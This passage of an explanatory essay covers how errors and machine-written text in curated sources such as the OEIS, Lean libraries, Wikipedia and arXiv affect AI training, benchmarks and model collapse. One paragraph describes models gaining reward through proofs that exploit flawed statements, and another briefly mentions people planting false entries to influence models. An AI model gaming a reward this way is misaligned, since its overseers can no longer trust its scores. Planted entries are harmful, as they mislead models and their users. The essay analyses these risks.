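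Most OEIS conjectures are closer to the ordinary theorems, because few people know them and so few would notice a mistranslation. The 492 statements are now public in *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of Lean statements, mostly without proofs. Its maintainers warn that formalising a statement without a proof is difficult. This is partly because people often discover a bad statement when they try to prove it.

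Once a curator has confirmed that a Lean statement means what the OEIS entry means, every later attempt can use it without repeating the check. But checking is still slow compared with solving. At $10 each, the successful attempts on 160 conjectures would have cost about $1,600 in computing, while a volunteer would need two weeks of full-time work to compare the 160 statements with their entries.

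Models can help decide which statements a person should read first. Tau Ceti's rubrics already tell AI reviewers to look for misformalizations, and the system that rewrote Adamczewski's proofs in English flagged the one at zero, although it wasn't asked to judge whether the statements were correct. The OEIS could also make conjectures easier to translate by requiring contributors to give the range of *n* in any new one. This would take a few words, and the contributor, who is best placed to supply them, can still be asked while the draft is under review.

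## What flawed entries do to models trained on these databases

A wrong note in an OEIS entry misleads the mathematicians who read it, and it can also reach AI systems. Developers use text from these databases to teach models to write, and they take questions with known answers from the databases to train or test models' abilities. Many chatbots also look up pages while they answer, so an entry can affect an answer even if the model never trained on it.

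### Why an error in a curated source counts for more

Language models learn mostly from text on the open web, but developers have tended to give Wikipedia extra weight. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3, Wikipedia made up about 0.6 percent of the available text but 3 percent of the text used in training. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, made up 82 percent of the available text but only 60 percent of the training text. An average Wikipedia sentence therefore appeared in training about seven times as often as an average Common Crawl sentence, so a false sentence in Wikipedia had about as much weight as the same sentence on seven Common Crawl pages.

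Meta trained its first Llama model, released in 2023, on about two and a half passes through Wikipedia and about one pass each through Common Crawl and arXiv, so not every curated collection is repeated more often than general web text. Developers of the strongest models have mostly stopped publishing such figures.

Flawed entries can also distort the scores of models tested on them. *Sequencelib*, the Lean library of OEIS sequences, is partly intended to provide tests for theorem provers and AI tools. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, built such a test from Mathlib. They had language models read the library's files and propose small facts that mathematicians often use but that Mathlib lacks. AI systems proved 1,506 of the resulting 4,028 statements. The researchers checked a sample of the rest and judged 78 percent mathematically sound. If the sample is representative, about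 555 of the 2,522 unproved statements are unsound, and even a perfect prover would probably score only about 86 percent.

Those unsound statements waste computing time, but they are unlikely to teach a model anything wrong, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. Statements that are too easy do more harm. A vacuous statement or a misformalized conjecture can have a valid proof, so developers who reward a model for every accepted proof would also reward proofs that exploit a flaw in the statement, such as a failure to exclude *n* = 0.

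Arbitrary but correct entries can distort a test. Suppose the OEIS had 400,000 ordinary sequences and accepted 100,000 relatives of Wechsler's, and a test asked models to find the rule behind randomly chosen sequences. A model that solved every relative and 30 percent of the others would score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 percent. That is 14 points higher than it would score on the old database, with no improvement in its mathematical ability. Huang and colleagues describe a similar risk for translation tests that take their reference texts from Wikipedia. If a language model influenced the reference text, other models will get higher scores for resembling that model.

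Errors in pages that chatbots look up are the easiest to correct, because an editor who repairs the page also repairs later answers, but they can reach many people first. AI platforms rely on Wikipedia to answer their users' questions, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Machine-written text often has unsuitable citations, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, and such text is especially misleading when a chatbot repeats it. A reader may then see a confident answer with a link to Wikipedia and a reference to a scientific paper, but no evidence that supports it.

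Even where machine-written articles are banned, an editor can write a sentence by hand and, in good faith, cite an AI-generated news site. French Wikipedia has more than 30,000 references to 2,187 news sites that consist largely of AI-generated articles, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). The French news outlet Next had identified about 20,000 such sites. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) announced that Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, were working together on a moderation tool aimed at these sites.

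People can also plant false entries deliberately to influence models, and careful review is a defence against that too.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen even if none of the machine-written texts contain mistakes.

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a population's heights follow one. A statistician measures *n* people and fits a curve to the results. She then discards the measurements, draws *n* invented heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats this many times.

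She estimates the curve's variance, a measure of its spread, as the average squared distance of the *n* heights from their own mean. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is 1 − 1/*n* times the variance of the curve that the heights came from. Every refit multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after *k* rounds it is (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* of the original. For *n* = 100, one round leaves 99 percent, and 50 rounds leave about 61 percent.

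Rare cases are affected most. In the original population, about one person in 370 is at least three standard deviations from the average height. On a curve with the same average and 61 percent of the variance, heights that extreme occur in about one person in 8,700. In a text collection, the equivalent of an extreme height would be an obscure beetle or a little-used theorem.

Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the average variance at 100 percent of its original value, but only because a few runs end up far too wide. A typical run still has about 60 percent of its variance left after 50 rounds.

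If she keeps all the data instead, each round adds 100 invented people to the pool, and she fits the next curve to everybody in it. The second batch is half of the pool, so its chance errors move the pooled mean half as far as they would alone, and the third batch, a third of the pool, moves it a third as far. The lost variance depends on the square of these movements, so the variance falls by 1 percent in the first round, about 1/4 of a percent in the second, about 1/9 in the third, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the total expected loss stays below 1.65 percent however long she continues.

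| Rounds, with *n* = 100 | Variance left if new data replace the old | Variance left if new data join the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known by training models on their predecessors' output. The same year Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage stays bounded when generated data accumulate alongside the original data. Later studies have mostly examined mixtures of new human and machine text, since real training sets receive both. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the exact variance of an estimated mean for any proportion of machine-generated data, with the π²/6 limit as the special case in which all the new data are generated.

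*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the more realistic case in which nobody can tell real data from model-generated data. It proves that the fitted curve still converges to the true one if each new batch contains any fixed share of real data, however small, and even if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. In an experiment with an image generator, varying the share of real data had effects consistent with the theory.

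But convergence is slower when less than half of the data are real. If more than half of each equal-sized batch is real, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, which is as fast as with purely real data. If the real share *r* is below half, the error in this set-up falls only in proportion to 1/*t*^(2*r*). Reducing it to a tenth then takes 100 times as many rounds when a quarter of the data are real, and 100,000 times as many when a tenth are.

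*Context Collapse* (2026), however, summarises a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is probably compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's result, because their generator improves as it is refitted, so its mistakes shrink. Other faults do not shrink. If one height in every thousand is too large by ten standard deviations, the average is too large by 0.01 standard deviations however large the sample is. With 10,000 people, ordinary sampling error is also about 0.01 standard deviations, and beyond that more data barely help.

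A wrong database entry that nobody corrects resembles this constant fault. Adding more copies of the same misread definition doesn't average out the error, so for curated collections, uncorrected errors seem a more serious problem than the gradual narrowing of the bell curve.

One remedy is to check generated data before training on them, much as volunteer reviewers check submissions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analysed this for a simple statistical model, with either a person or a better model as the checker. Training on checked data improves the model at first, but in the long run the model converges on the checker's knowledge. Unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. Lean is close to perfectly reliable for checking proofs, but not for checking definitions.

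*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes adding random noise to keep generated examples from bunching together. Noise can restore variety, but it can't recover rare facts that a model has lost.

### How much of the text machines wrote

Estimates of machine-written text in Wikipedia are low, but they cover different sets of articles. The figure of about 5 percent of new English articles in August 2024 came from detectors set to flag only 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged smaller shares in German, French and Italian. Huang and colleagues studied existing articles. They had a model revise some of Wikipedia's best articles from before ChatGPT, noted which words became more or less common, and looked for the same shifts in later text. They subtracted the trend the method found in the years before ChatGPT,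 when there should have been no effect.

In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran their own AI-text detector on 5.7 million sections of 1.34 million arXiv papers. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of sections from 2016 to 2022. The flagged share rose to 4.1 percent in 2023 and 25.4 percent in the first seven months of 2026.

The detector also estimates what a model did to a text, and it classed most of the flagged sections as polished or paraphrased. It classed fewer than 2 percent of them as written from scratch by a model, which would be under 0.5 percent of all sections in 2026. The style of conclusions, discussions and related-work sections changed most, while methods and results changed less. The parts that record what researchers did are the most useful to a future model, and they seem the least affected.

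*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied two methods to the abstracts of computer science papers. One estimates the machine-influenced share of a group of papers from the adjectives in them, and the researchers corrected it for false alarms on papers from before ChatGPT. The other, Pangram, judges each abstract individually. The two gave fairly similar results for ordinary research papers in 2025 but different ones for surveys and position papers. Pangram flagged the full text of only 58 percent of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, so a machine-written abstract often belongs to a paper that a person wrote. Both studies cover only papers that arXiv posted, and its moderators had already rejected some of the worst submissions.

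For comparison, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the ordinary web is AI-generated by sampling 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and correcting two detectors' results for their error rates. Pew Research Center used a single detector on English pages and found a much lower share in July 2026. Part of the gap may arise because Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that a model had only edited.

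| Text | Who measured it | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, some categories | Huang and colleagues | about 1% |
| arXiv sections, January to July 2026 | Li and colleagues | 25.4% |
| Computer science abstracts, 2025, research papers | Elazar and Antoniak | 18.9% or 23.3%, depending on the method |
| Computer science abstracts, 2025, surveys and position papers | Elazar and Antoniak | 28.2% or 43.3%, depending on the method |
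| Web pages, August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues | about 24% |
| English web pages, July 2026 | Pew Research Center | 10% |

The share of machine text was 11.6 percent on the few hundred most central sites, which include Wikimedia, and 27.5 percent on the least central ones. The overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. Wikipedia's relative lack of machine text will therefore become more valuable to developers if its editors can preserve it. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban on machine-written articles as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". Many of Wikipedia's other language editions don't fit that description.

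### Wikipedias in small languages

In September 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which once had about 1,500 articles. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over the edition and found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of its articles. A growing number were machine translations. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition, but more bad text arrived, and he eventually asked Wikipedia to close it. Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

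Small languages have little text for training translation programs, and Wikipedia may supply much of it. Bad translations there teach the next program to translate badly, and people paste its output into new articles. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites the argument that languages with little digital text may suffer collapse earlier and more severely than others. Smaller samples of a bell curve also lose variance faster. After 50 rounds of replacement, a sample of 10,000 keeps 99.5 percent of its variance, a sample of 100 keeps 61 percent, and a sample of 10 keeps 0.5 percent.

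Small editions also have few editors who can notice a bad sentence, and software is a poor substitute. When Visokay and colleagues tested one of their two detectors on texts in several languages, it caught only 15 percent of the machine-written text that wasn't in English. OKA, the group whose contractors added errors to translated articles, told 404 Media that its translators must now run each draft through a second model that looks for discrepancies. That may work between English and French, but for Greenlandic the second model would have been trained on the same scarce text as the first.

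Other editions of Wikipedia have far more machine-made articles. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions were created automatically, and that one user generated over a million articles in Egyptian Arabic. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles on a set of concepts in many languages. Bots or Wikipedia's translation tool produced 41.5 percent of those in Swahili, 13 percent in Vietnamese, and at most 7 percent in most European languages. The two Vietnamese figures probably differ because people write the articles on major concepts, while bots produce thousands of short ones on villages or species.

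Some of this data is accurate. Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from American census results, and a program that copies a population figure into a fixed sentence will usually get it right. But a million articles made from a few templates contain only a few kinds of sentence, so a model that learned a language from them would learn very little of it. The Greenlandic articles were worse because their sentences were also wrong.

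### What strict gates cost

Closing the Greenlandic edition kept bad text out, but it also removed a place where fluent speakers could have written good articles. Other strict rules have the same two effects on a smaller scale.

arXiv's peer-review requirement for surveys and position papers in computer science falls very unevenly. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that such papers make up 49 percent of the section on computers and society but only 2 percent of the one on computer vision. A future model would therefore find much less recent discussion of AI's social effects on arXiv than of image recognition. They also estimated that almost six times as many machine-written papers in computer science are ordinary research papers, which the rule doesn't touch. This weakens the case for the rule as a way to keep machine text out. Saving moderators' time is a separate argument.

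Mathlib's high standard leaves some material out of the library. Moreira and Stubbs started Sequencelib after Mathlib's maintainers told them that results about Sylvester's sequence (2, 3, 7, 43 and so on, each term one more than the product of all earlier ones) didn't belong there. Their project went on to formalise 25,000 sequences, so the refusal did little lasting damage. The 1,506 facts that AI systems proved for Liu and colleagues show a larger gap. Mathlib has merged only a small selection from a pilot, although that doesn't mean it refused the rest. Until a fact is added, every person or model who needs it has to prove it again, and a model may fail to complete the longer proof.

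Buzzard made the strongest version of this complaint when he proposed his careless library, but others in the discussion replied that careful design is what makes the models useful. Anatole Dedecker doubted that an AI could prove anything without such design. Matthew Ballard argued that long, clumsy proofs make models perform worse, and that rewarding tighter code would make them better at formal mathematics. Shreyas Srinivas predicted diminishing returns once models learn from a collection of poorly linked definitions far bigger than Mathlib.

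Lean Pool and Tau Ceti together already have 21.4 million lines, some of them written by people, compared with Mathlib's 2.36 million. If a developer trained on all three without weighting them, only about a tenth of the text would come from Mathlib. The developer would have to repeat Mathlib nine times to bring its share up to half, which is easy as long as the collections stay separate. If Mathlib had merged the same code, nobody could easily tell it apart from the rest of the library.

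Strict rules also take up volunteers' time, because somebody has to enforce them and answer the people they turn away, and the supply of new volunteers may be shrinking. InternetUA reported that human traffic to Wikipedia had fallen by 8 percent while visits from AI bots increased. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reported a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI-written summaries had cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent, though Google disputes the measure. Editors usually start as readers, so fewer readers probably means fewer editors later. In June 2026 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales asked AI companies to pay a fair share of the cost of serving their bots, and said several large technology companies had signed agreements with Wikipedia. Some of that money could pay for tools that save editors' time.

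A hypothetical database has 10,000 entries, 1 percent of them wrong, and receives 1,000 machine-generated results, of which 900 are correct. If it rejects them all, it loses 900 correct entries. If it accepts them all, it will have 200 errors in 11,000 entries, raising its error rate from 1 to 1.8 percent. Volunteers would need 500 hours to check the results at half an hour each. The database could also publish the unchecked results separately, labeled with how they were produced and what has not yet been checked. Developers could then leave them out of training or give them less weight, and volunteers could move the useful ones into the main collection when they had time.

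Labels would also help with the slow convergence that Turgeman and Tirer found, since the two conclude that distinguishing generated data from other data matters most when there is a lot of it. A database can ask contributors how they made an entry, which takes less work than running a detector years later and may be more accurate. But contributors will answer honestly only if they don't lose their submission for it, as can happen at SocArXiv. If they hide their use of a model, future models would train on their text without a label.
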